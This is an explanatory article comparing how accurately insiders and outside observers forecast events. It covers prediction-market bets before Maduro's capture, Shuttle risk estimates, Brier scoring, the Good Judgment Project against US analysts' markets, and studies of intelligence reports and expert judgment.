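# Whether insiders or outside observers forecast consequential events more accurately

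## Who counts as an insider, and how can two forecasters be compared?

Governments, investors and companies rely on forecasts of such things as whether a war will start, whether a rocket will fail and when a product will be ready. These forecasts may come from insiders, who hold non-public information about the event or help bring it about, or from outsiders, who work from public sources and have no part in it. Insiders often know more, but they may also want a particular outcome, face pressure to say certain things in public, or put too much trust in what only they know. Researchers can test whether insiders forecast better on balance, but the answer depends a good deal on how they set up the comparison.

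Two very different forecasts preceded the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Before the raid, Fortune (2026) reported, the odds on Polymarket that US forces would capture Maduro by 31 January had been as low as 5.5%, while a rival market, Kalshi, put the chance that he would leave office before February at 7%. An American soldier named Gannon Ken Van Dyke allegedly bet against these odds. The Justice Department's press release on his indictment, *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, put his winnings at more than $400,000. IBTimes UK's *Secret Service Officer Makes Fortune Betting On Polymarket*, whose headline misstates his employer, reported that an account opened around 26 December placed some 13 bets, staked about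 $33,000 and made a profit of $409,881 after the raid of 3 January. Those figures imply an average price of roughly seven and a half cents per dollar of payout. The charges were still unproven in August 2026, when prosecutors urged a judge to reject Van Dyke's motion to dismiss them, according to ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026).

The case is weak evidence about insiders in general, although on the facts alleged Van Dyke surely did know better than the market. He never stated a probability, and buying at seven cents implies only that he put the chance higher than 7%. One raid also doesn't prove the market's price wrong, since events with a 5.5% chance happen about one time in eighteen. Finally, the bets made the news because the raid went ahead, whereas a soldier who bets on an operation that his commanders then cancel loses his money without attracting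 attention.

### Secrets, expertise and a stake

The word "insider" covers people in quite different positions. The soldier had secret information. A professor who has studied Venezuelan politics for thirty years has expertise but may never have seen a classified page, and may or may not be an insider. An official who decides whether the raid goes ahead is involved in the outcome, and so has some control over it and a reason to care how it looks.

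These did not go together in an older dispute, over the safety of NASA's Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He also listed four estimates of the chance of a main engine failure: 1 in 100,000 from NASA management; 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne; 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall center; and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent engineer who consulted for NASA.

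All four parties had some access to non-public information, so access alone cannot explain why their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand or more. The estimates correlated more closely with what each party had at stake than with what it knew. The managers and the manufacturer, who had the most to lose from a high estimate of risk, gave the lowest ones. Feynman concluded that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but left open whether the exaggeration was meant for management itself or for the public. The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and the crew died on two of them, a rate of about 1 in 68.

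Milder pressure is common. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the Washington think tank IFP, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin suggest that experts may hide their true opinions because of professional obligations or fear for their reputations, and that a department that funds science has reasons to describe its own projects too favorably. An insider's press statement may therefore be a poor guide to what the insider believes, and comparing the accuracy of such statements with that of outsiders' private estimates measures candor as well as forecasting skill.

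### Why the "inside view" is something else

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used "inside view" to mean reasoning from the details of the case at hand, whoever is forecasting, and "outside view" to mean reasoning from the record of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view. They argued that people who treat their problem as unique rely on plans and scenarios and neglect past statistics.

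One person can hold both the inside and the outside view, as Kahneman describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated his own team slightly below average. Yet the estimate he had written minutes earlier was as optimistic as everyone else's, an example of the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. The book took another eight years to finish.

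Fox was an insider and an expert throughout, and he learned nothing new between his two answers. Kahneman had only asked him a different question. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the second answer a fluke. He defends the outside view on the more general grounds that a forecaster can estimate roughly where the answer lies from a well-chosen set of similar cases, then adjust up or down for the details of the case at hand.

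The 40% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. A base rate depends on which cases count as similar. NASA's range safety officer, another insider taking the outside view, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and said special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison, arguing that those rockets had carried no crew and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

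Outsiders take the inside view too, as when an amateur counts tanks in satellite photographs and reasons about a general's next move. The meaning of "outside view" has since expanded, according to the entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, and the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* cites a 2021 proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo to replace both terms with clearer ones. Kahneman's narrow sense is the useful one for comparing forecasters.

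### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are usually compared by their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score works out to

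*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the uncertainty of the event, which forecasters can reduce only by learning more. The term (*p* − *q*)² is a penalty that disappears only when the forecast *p* equals the true chance *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that such a rule encourages honesty, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

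A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Someone who knows only the base rate can be calibrated by forecasting it every time, so calibration doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

Suppose an event happens in 70% of cases. A calibrated outsider who cannot tell the cases apart says 70% every time and scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An insider has private information that sorts the cases into two equal groups, with true chances of 90% and 50%. A calibrated insider gives those chances as forecasts and scores 0.09 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, an average of 0.17. If the insider instead leans toward "yes" and says 100% and 80%, the bias adds 0.01 and 0.09 to the group scores, raising them to 0.10 and 0.34. The average is then 0.22, which is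 worse than the outsider's 0.21 even though the insider has more information.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a general method of splitting an average score that also works here. The score equals the uncertainty of the outcome, minus the forecaster's discrimination (how much the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones), plus miscalibration. The table applies this method to the three forecasters above and to a fourth, an outsider who says 90% or 50% depending on mood.

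| Forecaster | Forecasts | Uncertainty | Minus discrimination | Plus miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated outsider | 70% always | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Calibrated insider | 90% or 50%, by group | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Biased insider | 100% or 80%, by group | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Erratic outsider | 90% or 50%, at random | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The private information improved this insider's score by 0.04, but the bias worsened it by 0.05. The insider stays ahead only while the squared misses average less than 0.04, which means typical misses of under 20 percentage points. The erratic outsider gives the same probabilities as the calibrated insider, equally often, but gets the worst score of all because the variation is unrelated to the outcome.

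### Bias, noise and missing information

The erratic outsider's forecasts suffer from noise, which is variation that does not track the outcome. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model that separates noise from two other sources of error. One is bias, a systematic tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. The other is missing information, the relevant evidence that the forecaster lacks or does not use.

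Separating the effects of noise, bias and missing information requires forecasts on many questions. The researchers used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people predicted world events between 2011 and 2015 as part of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They estimate that eliminating noise would have cut ordinary participants' Brier scores by roughly 50%, eliminating bias by about 25%, and complete information by the remaining 25%. On a set of 140 questions, the best 2% of participants each year, the "superforecasters", scored 0.08, while untrained individuals scored 0.19. Less noise accounted for more of that gap than better information did.

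So an outsider can close much of the gap with an insider just by being consistent. But the shares are averages over a very mixed set of questions, from bond yields to Ebola. On a question like the Maduro raid, almost all the useful information was secret. The researchers also concede that their noise term may include systematic effects that the model leaves out.

Even a proper score does not guarantee that forecasters report what they believe. In the last days before a question closed, the superforecasters pushed their probabilities too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to rank first. Lowering a forecast from 5% to 0.5% slightly improves the score nearly every time, and brings a heavy penalty only in the rare case that the event happens.

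### Combining forecasts

Most published comparisons involve groups, so they require aggregation, which means combining many forecasts into one. A prediction market, for example, does this through its price. A prediction poll collects stated probabilities and combines them by a formula, which may be a plain average or give more weight to people with good records.

Averaging forecasts doesn't make full use of information that only one forecaster has. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of two well-calibrated doctors. One sees only a patient's MRI scan and the other only the blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor. If half of such patients are healthy to begin with and the two tests err independently, the combined figure is nearly 99%, but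 the median and every kind of mean of the two forecasts are still 90%.

How much this matters depends on why forecasters disagree. If they disagree because of random error, averaging is the right method. In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) assumed that people disagree because they hold or use different evidence. Aggregators designed on that assumption outperformed the standard ones on two sets of real forecasts. Their model did not treat noise separately, so it does not contradict the later finding that noise is the largest avoidable error. Forecasters probably disagree for both reasons. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate formulas also reduce bias and draw out information.

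When insiders and outsiders are compared, if one side has a better formula for combining its forecasts, the result reflects the formula as much as the people. This is a large part of what went wrong with the well-known claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%. Comparing a crowd of outsiders with a single insider has the same defect. A market price is also not always a pure outsider's forecast, since insiders can trade too. Van Dyke's purchases, if he made them, would have raised the odds slightly.

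### What a fair comparison needs

Insiders and outsiders have to answer the same questions, because questions differ in difficulty. A perfectly calibrated forecaster averages a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 on toss-ups and less than 0.05 on events with a 5% chance. Someone with a low score may therefore have picked easy questions.

The forecasts must also date from the same time, since most events become easier to predict as they approach. Satopää and colleagues (2021) compared groups on their forecasts 30 days before each question was settled. Even then, a forecaster who updates daily has an advantage over an agency that reports quarterly. Leech and Yagudin complain that studies often fail to control for how often the two sides update, the size of the crowds, or even whether both sides answered the same questions.

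Forecasts must also be recorded before the event. People who know the outcome tend to remember being less surprised by it than they were. Feynman's Shuttle figures are open to this doubt because his inquiry interviewed the engineers after Challenger was lost, when a pessimistic estimate was easier to give.

Cases should not be chosen by their outcome, and public debate breaks this condition more often than any other. After a disaster, journalists look for whoever predicted it. Lerch and colleagues point to the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and use a simulation to show why such fame is a poor guide to forecasting skill. They compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who adds a large constant to the ideal forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes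 alone, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

Scoring only the cases in which the event occurred also reverses the true order of the forecasters in the table. The biased insider gets 0.014, the calibrated outsider 0.090 and the calibrated insider 0.096. Biegert and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared three AI weather models with a leading physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only the records that occurred, but the AI models, which predicted extremes too rarely, generally did better on measures that also penalize false alarms.

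A fair comparison also needs enough questions. In the worked example, the calibrated insider has a real and fairly large advantage over the outsider, but chance variation in outcomes hides it when there are few questions. The expected gap of 0.04 reaches twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance, only after about 70 independent questions. Studies of rare events such as wars and coups seldom have that many.

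### Forecasts that change the event

Forecasts often affect the events they predict, but all of this scoring assumes that they don't. Lerch and colleagues mention marketing research on forecasts that influence which products a company develops or advertises, and so affect the sales they were meant to predict. Insiders have this problem more than outsiders do, because people with power over the outcome listen to them, or because they hold that power themselves.

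The effect can give a good forecast a bad score. Suppose an intelligence agency correctly judges an attack 80% likely and publishes a warning, and the attacker, having lost the advantage of surprise, becomes half as likely to strike. The true chance is now 40%. The agency's expected Brier score is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, which is worse than the 0.24 expected for an outsider who said 40% for no good reason. The effect can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are. If a company announces a product for June and then moves staff onto the project to meet the date, its forecast is accurate because it controls the outcome, which is little evidence of how well it would forecast events it cannot influence.

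Researchers can prevent publication of a forecast from affecting the event by collecting forecasts privately, but this does not help when the forecaster's own superiors act on the forecast. Researchers can also ask what will happen if nobody acts on the forecast, but if somebody does act, there is no outcome against which to score the answer.

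## Do analysts with classified information out-predict people who have only public sources?

Intelligence agencies are a good place to test whether private information improves forecasts, because their analysts can read intercepted messages and other secrets that outsiders never see. The most famous evidence cited for the claim that secrets don't help is a study in which talented amateurs, using only public sources, forecast world events roughly 30% better than US analysts did. But most of that gap seems to come from how the two sides combined their forecasts.

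### Where the "30 percent" came from

On 1 November 2013, David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* made public a participant's report that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters had beaten the average analyst with access to intercepts by about 30%. Ignatius used the figure to argue that the National Security Agency, whose mass surveillance Edward Snowden had exposed, was collecting data without enough judgment about what it needed. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the project, added that too much information can overwhelm analysts and make their forecasts worse.

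Even in that wording, the comparison is between the best forecasters using only public sources and the average analyst with classified information, and the best analysts presumably beat the average analyst too.

Later accounts soon dropped these qualifications. In April 2014, The Washington Times, relaying an NPR report, said that the average person could often predict events better than experts with inside information. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper for Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor, put the superforecasters' lead over analysts with classified access at "over 30%". The project's investigators had written much the same in a 2017 paper, citing a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and three colleagues.

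Goldstein's study did not test the superforecasters as a group. This came to light in 2022, after the forum user technicalities, Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb reviewed the research on forecasters and experts in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They called the 30% claim a misconception but still described the winning side as superforecasters. A reader objected that the pool had consisted mostly of ordinary volunteers. Yagudin at first defended the wording, citing the 2017 paper, but the reviewers corrected it after Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

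The study is probably not the source of Ignatius's number either. Its questions ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014, and fewer than 20% of them had closed by the day of his column, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work at Good Judgment. They suggest he may have seen results from the previous year, when superforecasters answered more than 100 questions, but they don't know. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, says that someone leaked early results to Ignatius and that much of the underlying information is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check the original 30%, so the argument has to depend on Goldstein's later comparison.

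### What Goldstein and colleagues compared

The insiders in the study were traders on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened in 2010 on the US agencies' classified network. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest, and about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts over the market's life.

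The outsiders were volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which was already winning IARPA's tournament against four other research teams. The project ran both prediction polls and a market, but most of the published argument concerns the volunteers in the polls. *Forecasting tournaments*, a 2014 article, reports that the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The intelligence community had chosen the questions, which, according to the article, covered subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe.

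Of the 161 questions in the tournament's third year, 139 also ran on the analysts' market, so both sides forecast the same events over the same months. The analysts' market scored 0.23 and the project's best method 0.15, where lower is better. The exact gap was 34.7%. (Forecasters in this tradition often use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the percentage is a safer guide than the raw scores.)

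The winning method was a formula called All Surveys Logit. It takes the most recent forecasts from a selection of the volunteers in the polls and weights them by each volunteer's past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. It then "extremizes" the combined forecast, pushing it away from 50% by an amount that the researchers tuned to give the best results.

The last step, extremizing, corrects the kind of overly cautious average that the two doctors produced. A common method is to raise the odds to a power. If the weighted average is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and squaring them gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. This improves the forecast if the volunteers hold different evidence, but makes it overconfident if they all have the same evidence.

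The analysts' forecasts were not treated this way. In a prediction market, traders who are more confident can bet more, so the price leans toward the views of whoever is most confident at the time, and nobody adjusts it afterward for the traders' past accuracy.

Goldstein and colleagues also picked All Surveys Logit after seeing the results, because it was the most accurate of about twenty methods. The best of twenty will usually look more accurate than it is, because it came first partly by luck. They answered that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, which suggests that luck in choosing the method had only a small effect.

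A flaw in the scoring may also have helped the amateurs. The researchers averaged each question's daily scores over the days it was open, then averaged across questions. But a question such as "Will the president fall by 1 June?" closes as soon as the president falls. If that happens on the second day, two days of forecasts make up the question's entire score, whereas if it never happens, those two days are a small part of a long average. Forecasters can therefore gain by exaggerating the chance of an early event, because this improves their score a lot if the event happens early and worsens it only slightly if it never happens. As technicalities and colleagues point out, the project rewarded its poll forecasters on this score, while traders on both markets worked under a different rule. How much difference this made is unknown.

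### Three results from similar amateurs

Goldstein and colleagues had more than one way of measuring the amateurs, and the choice decides who wins.

| How the project combined its amateurs' forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the poll forecasts | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Best weighted and extremized formula | 34.7% better |

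The middle row is the fairest comparison because both markets used the same trading mechanism, an automated market maker that always quotes a price, so a lone trader can buy or sell without waiting for a partner. Leech and Yagudin give the 10% figure in their article for IFP. Applied to the analysts' 0.23, it implies a score of about 0.21 for the amateurs' market. Replacing that market with the best formula for the amateurs' polls lowered the score from 0.21 to 0.15, which is about 70% of the famous gap. Yagudin expects the same formula would have improved the analysts' forecasts too, but nobody has published that test.

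The 10% difference was not statistically significant on 139 questions, but the two groups may have differed in accuracy. The amateurs may have been somewhat better, or the analysts slightly better and unlucky. Still, the analysts' access to classified information gave them no visible advantage.

In Good Judgment's reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede much of this. They acknowledge that they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster outdid any individual analyst, and that imprecise language on the company's website added to the confusion. They stand by the 34.7% as a result for the project's best methods. In the tournament's fourth year, the project also ran a market for superforecasters only, and its chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between that market and the All Surveys Logit formula on the same questions. Because the formula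 had beaten the analysts' market the year before, they call this indirect evidence the closest anyone can come to comparing the superforecasters' market with the analysts'.

The argument combines two results from different years and different questions, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding equality. But it weakens the simplest explanation of the 34.7%, that polls beat markets, because a market did about as well as the formula once the project had picked its traders for their track records. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) provides similar evidence. It compared polls and markets, found that using elite forecasters helped in both, and recommends small, select crowds.

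Selecting forecasters for skill can produce a gap of this size without any difference in access to secrets. Karvetski compared superforecasters with members of the public on Good Judgment's open website, where both groups worked from public sources. He used 108 questions over six years and matched forecasts made on the same question on the same day. The individual superforecasters' error scores were 35.9% lower. When he combined each group's forecasts, the gap narrowed to 25.1%. The analysts' market was open to thousands of people who did not have to prove any skill at forecasting. A market restricted to its best traders would have been a fairer comparison with the project's best method.

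### Why the secrets may not have shown

The analysts may have had little classified information relevant to the questions they forecast. Traders on their market picked their own questions, and Ruhl points out that a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. Some may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. A security clearance also doesn't give access to every file, and a trader who hadn't seen the intelligence on a question was in the same position as an outsider.

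The choice of questions matters just as much. An intercept would probably add little to a forecast of the oil price, which thousands of traders already watch. But Warren Hatch of Good Judgment told Popular Science, in *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, that his company's forecasts don't add much when there is little public information, as when leaders base decisions on classified data. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which US intelligence predicted well before most public forecasters did, was closer to the situation Hatch described. An average over 139 mixed questions could hide a large advantage for the analysts on a few of them.

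The two groups also worked under different conditions. The project's volunteers received gift cards worth $150 for a year's work, according to a participant in the discussion of Arb's review. Ruhl adds that a market on a classified network can admit only a limited number of people, so trading is thin. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that an automated market works better than a conventional exchange when there is little trading, so the analysts at least had the more suitable design.

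The analysts may also have had useful secrets but used them poorly. Goldstein and colleagues listed this among their possible explanations, alongside pay and the method of combining forecasts. They drew on experiments by Travers and colleagues on the secrecy heuristic, a tendency to treat secrecy as a sign of quality. According to Ruhl's white paper, people in the experiments gave secret information more weight than public information and judged it to be of higher quality.

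Classified information could make an analyst's forecast worse if the analyst overreacts to it. Suppose public sources justify a 30% chance of a coup, and an intercepted call raises the true chance to 45%. An outsider who doesn't know about the call says 30% and receives a penalty of (0.30 − 0.45)², or about 0.02. An analyst who overreacts to the call and says 75% receives a penalty of (0.75 − 0.45)², or 0.09, and would have done better without the intercept. In general, classified information makes a forecast worse when it moves the forecast more than twice as far as it should.

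It is unclear whether this happened on the analysts' market. The experiments tested how people judge information labeled secret, and Goldstein's study didn't measure how traders weighed their classified information. The heuristic also probably doesn't explain most of the 34.7% gap, because it would have hurt the analysts just as much in the comparison of the two markets, where the gap was only about 10%. At most, it might explain why access to secrets brought no visible gain.

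### Written reports against the analysts' own market

Presidents and ministers mostly get intelligence as prose reports, so even an accurate prediction market among analysts doesn't show how accurate those reports are. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compares the two. The people who wrote the reports, the readers who interpreted them and the traders on the market all worked inside the intelligence system, so the study tests forecasting methods, not whether classified information improves forecasts.

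Researchers took 41 intelligence reports from between October 2012 and May 2014, each the consensus of several specialists from several agencies, and drew from them 99 questions to post on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. The main difficulty was determining what the reports had predicted. In an invented example that mimics the real reports, analysts have "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence, and "cannot rule out" that one group might confront another's militia. The matching question asks whether the two groups will fight by a set date, with at least 100 deaths in a week.

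Five experienced analysts who did not trade on the market converted the reports' wording into probabilities. For each question, an analyst first gave a personal probability, then read the report and gave the probability it seemed to imply. The analyst then adjusted that figure for events since publication and finally gave a revised personal probability. Most questions had only two or three readers because few people had permission to see the reports.

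On average, the probabilities inferred from the reports were 0.416 away from the outcome and the market's were 0.302 away, a difference of 0.114. Brier scores gave substantively the same result.

Traders in the market could use news that came out after the reports, which were between 13 and 237 days old when the questions went up. But the market's lead shrank as the delay grew, when it should have widened if newer information explained it. The lead was 0.170 for delays of 10 to 35 days, 0.117 for 36 to 50 days and only 0.017 for longer delays. When the readers were allowed to adjust for recent events, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394.

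Neither the market nor the reports did well in absolute terms. Of the 24 events that readers took the reports to rate at between 60% and 80%, 8 happened, as did 4 of the 15 events with market probabilities in that range. Only about 18 of all 99 events happened. Taking the middle of each probability band, the Brier score is about 0.14 for the market and about 0.22 for the reports. A forecast of 18% for every event would have scored about 0.15. Nobody knew the overall rate beforehand, but both groups would have done considerably better if they had expected fewer events to happen.

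### Mandel's objection

David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, doubted that the readers' estimates captured what the reports predicted (Mandel, 2019). He argued that people who have just written down their own forecast can't put it out of their minds when they try to work out somebody else's. Reanalyzing the data, he found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' personal probabilities and the ones they attributed to the reports. Across the five readers, the accuracy of these two sets of probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. In his view, Stastny and Lehner had compared the market with five analysts who happened not to trade on it.

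Those five did rather well when they spoke for themselves. Counting each reader's forecast separately, Mandel calculated these Brier scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Interpretation adjusted for recent events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

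The difference between the market and the readers' first personal forecasts is far too small to be meaningful. After reading the reports, the readers, who worked alone, scored better than the market, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Mandel also noted that traders could choose their questions and decide when to update, while analysts who write reports usually answer to managers and are assigned their topics.

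Stastny and Lehner had foreseen part of the objection. They defended inferring numbers from prose because it judges experts on the kind of forecasts they normally write, whereas earlier studies could be called unfair for requiring experts to give numbers. They accepted that the method is noisy. They also tested whether readers' own views influenced their interpretations, by checking whether a reader whose own estimate was above the group's average also gave an above-average interpretation. This happened in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% if the two were independent. They called the effect small and concluded that the readers had done a reasonable job.

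Mandel has the stronger argument, though his correlations don't prove as much as he suggests. A competent reader and a competent report will often agree because they rely on the same evidence. The 0.98 correlation comes from just five people, who had not all read the same reports. But he is right on his main point, that the reports' apparent accuracy depends partly on who read them. The best of the five readers had a Brier score of 0.145 and the worst 0.362.

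Part of the problem was how the reports were written. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability implied by the same report were at least 50 percentage points apart, so a policymaker could not reliably have worked out the intended probability from the text. The reports still contained useful analysis. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast away from the report's apparent conclusion, and in 32 of those their forecast became more accurate. They seem to have learned something from the report's explanation even though they rejected its prediction.

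### The Canadian record

Canadian analysts were much more accurate. Mandel and Alan Barnes, a former member of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, scored the forecasts of two of the Secretariat's teams, which inform government leaders about the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). The study covered more than 1,500 forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011, according to *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014), a blog post about The Economist's coverage.

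The Canadian analysts gave their judgments as numerical probabilities, so nobody had to interpret their wording. Stastny and Lehner compare the results with their own using a calibration index, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.016, the US market 0.047 and the US reports 0.097. The square roots of these scores give a typical gap of about 13 percentage points for the Canadians, 22 for the market and 31 for the reports. Some of the Canadians' advantage may reflect easier questions. Stastny and Lehner thought their own questions were unusually hard, and the Canadians were better calibrated on their easy questions than on their hard ones.

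In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports. They could score the 2,013 that used terms they could translate into numbers, such as "likely". These forecasts were very well calibrated and separated likely from unlikely events well. The result does not cover the other 44%, which may well include the vaguest statements, the hardest to prove wrong.

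The Canadians' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than the word implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident in the forecasts that mattered most for policy. Mandel suggests this is because analysts who must answer for their mistakes have a reason to hedge. Underconfidence is easy to correct, unlike missing information. If an agency knows that events its analysts rate 80% likely happen 90% of the time, it can raise the figure before passing it on, much as the project's formula pushed its volunteers' forecasts away from 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that recalibration removed much of the error.

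The Canadian record shows that an agency with secret sources can forecast accurately over many years. But no group of outsiders answered the same questions, so it is unclear whether the secrets made the forecasts accurate. The superforecasters were also well calibrated, without access to secrets.

### Why nobody has run the decisive test

US agencies have the data for a much better comparison but have made little use of it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, found no system for scoring the accuracy of published estimates across the agencies. Reviewers grade how well analysts follow approved procedures, and inquiries examine conspicuous failures, but neither shows how often the estimates are right. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn against using tournament forecasts to judge the accuracy of published estimates, which go through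 a long review that could make them more or less accurate.

*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, by Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, reports that many people in the agencies resist scientific measurement of accuracy and prefer to judge analysis by critical review. Similar attitudes hurt the analysts' prediction market. Its funding ran out in 2020, and one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the agencies had ignored the market and the project's polls. About 60% of the answers mentioned bureaucratic politics, including specialists' fear of losing status and analysts' fear that a bad score would count against them. In addition, 56% mentioned that decision-makers have little interest in numerical probabilities.

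Mandel has proposed a cleaner trial of the methods, in which an agency would give the same questions to its prediction market and to analysts working conventionally. Some of those analysts would use the approved verbal terms and others would state numbers, which would separate the effect of vague language from the effect of the crowd. To measure the value of secrets, an agency would need a different experiment. For each question, it could show the classified file to a random half of a group of analysts, then combine each half's forecasts with the same formula.

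## Does expert knowledge help when both sides see the same public information?

An intelligence analyst may have both secret information and subject knowledge that an amateur lacks. Researchers can isolate the effect of subject knowledge by comparing specialists with non-specialists who work from the same public information. In the studies that come closest to this, specialists clearly beat members of the public but have little or no lead over other well-educated forecasters, and amateurs selected for accuracy have matched or beaten them. However, most of the questions concerned politics, epidemics or simple experiments, and expertise may help more in more technical subjects.

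### Twenty years of political forecasts

The best-known evidence is Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost twenty years, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give the total as about 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. Both figures probably describe the same data, because the experts rated the chance of each of three possible answers to every question.

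Collins says a typical question in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* was whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The experts barely beat assigning each answer a one-in-three chance. They did slightly worse than assuming that recent trends would continue, and far worse than statistical models. But they did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that popular accounts of the book rarely mention.

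Specialists in Tetlock's study forecast no better in their own fields than other experts did. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that knowledge beyond about the level of an attentive reader of The Economist helps little, and that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing. But when technicalities and colleagues checked Tetlock's book, they found that the non-specialists in the main comparison, whom he called dilettantes, were experts with PhDs forecasting outside their precise areas rather than ordinary magazine readers. The undergraduates, who were the closest to laypeople in the study, did badly.

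Tetlock's book also cannot show whether talented amateurs beat experts, though people often cite it on that question. His study did not include amateurs selected for their forecasting record, because nobody identified such people until the IARPA tournament years later.

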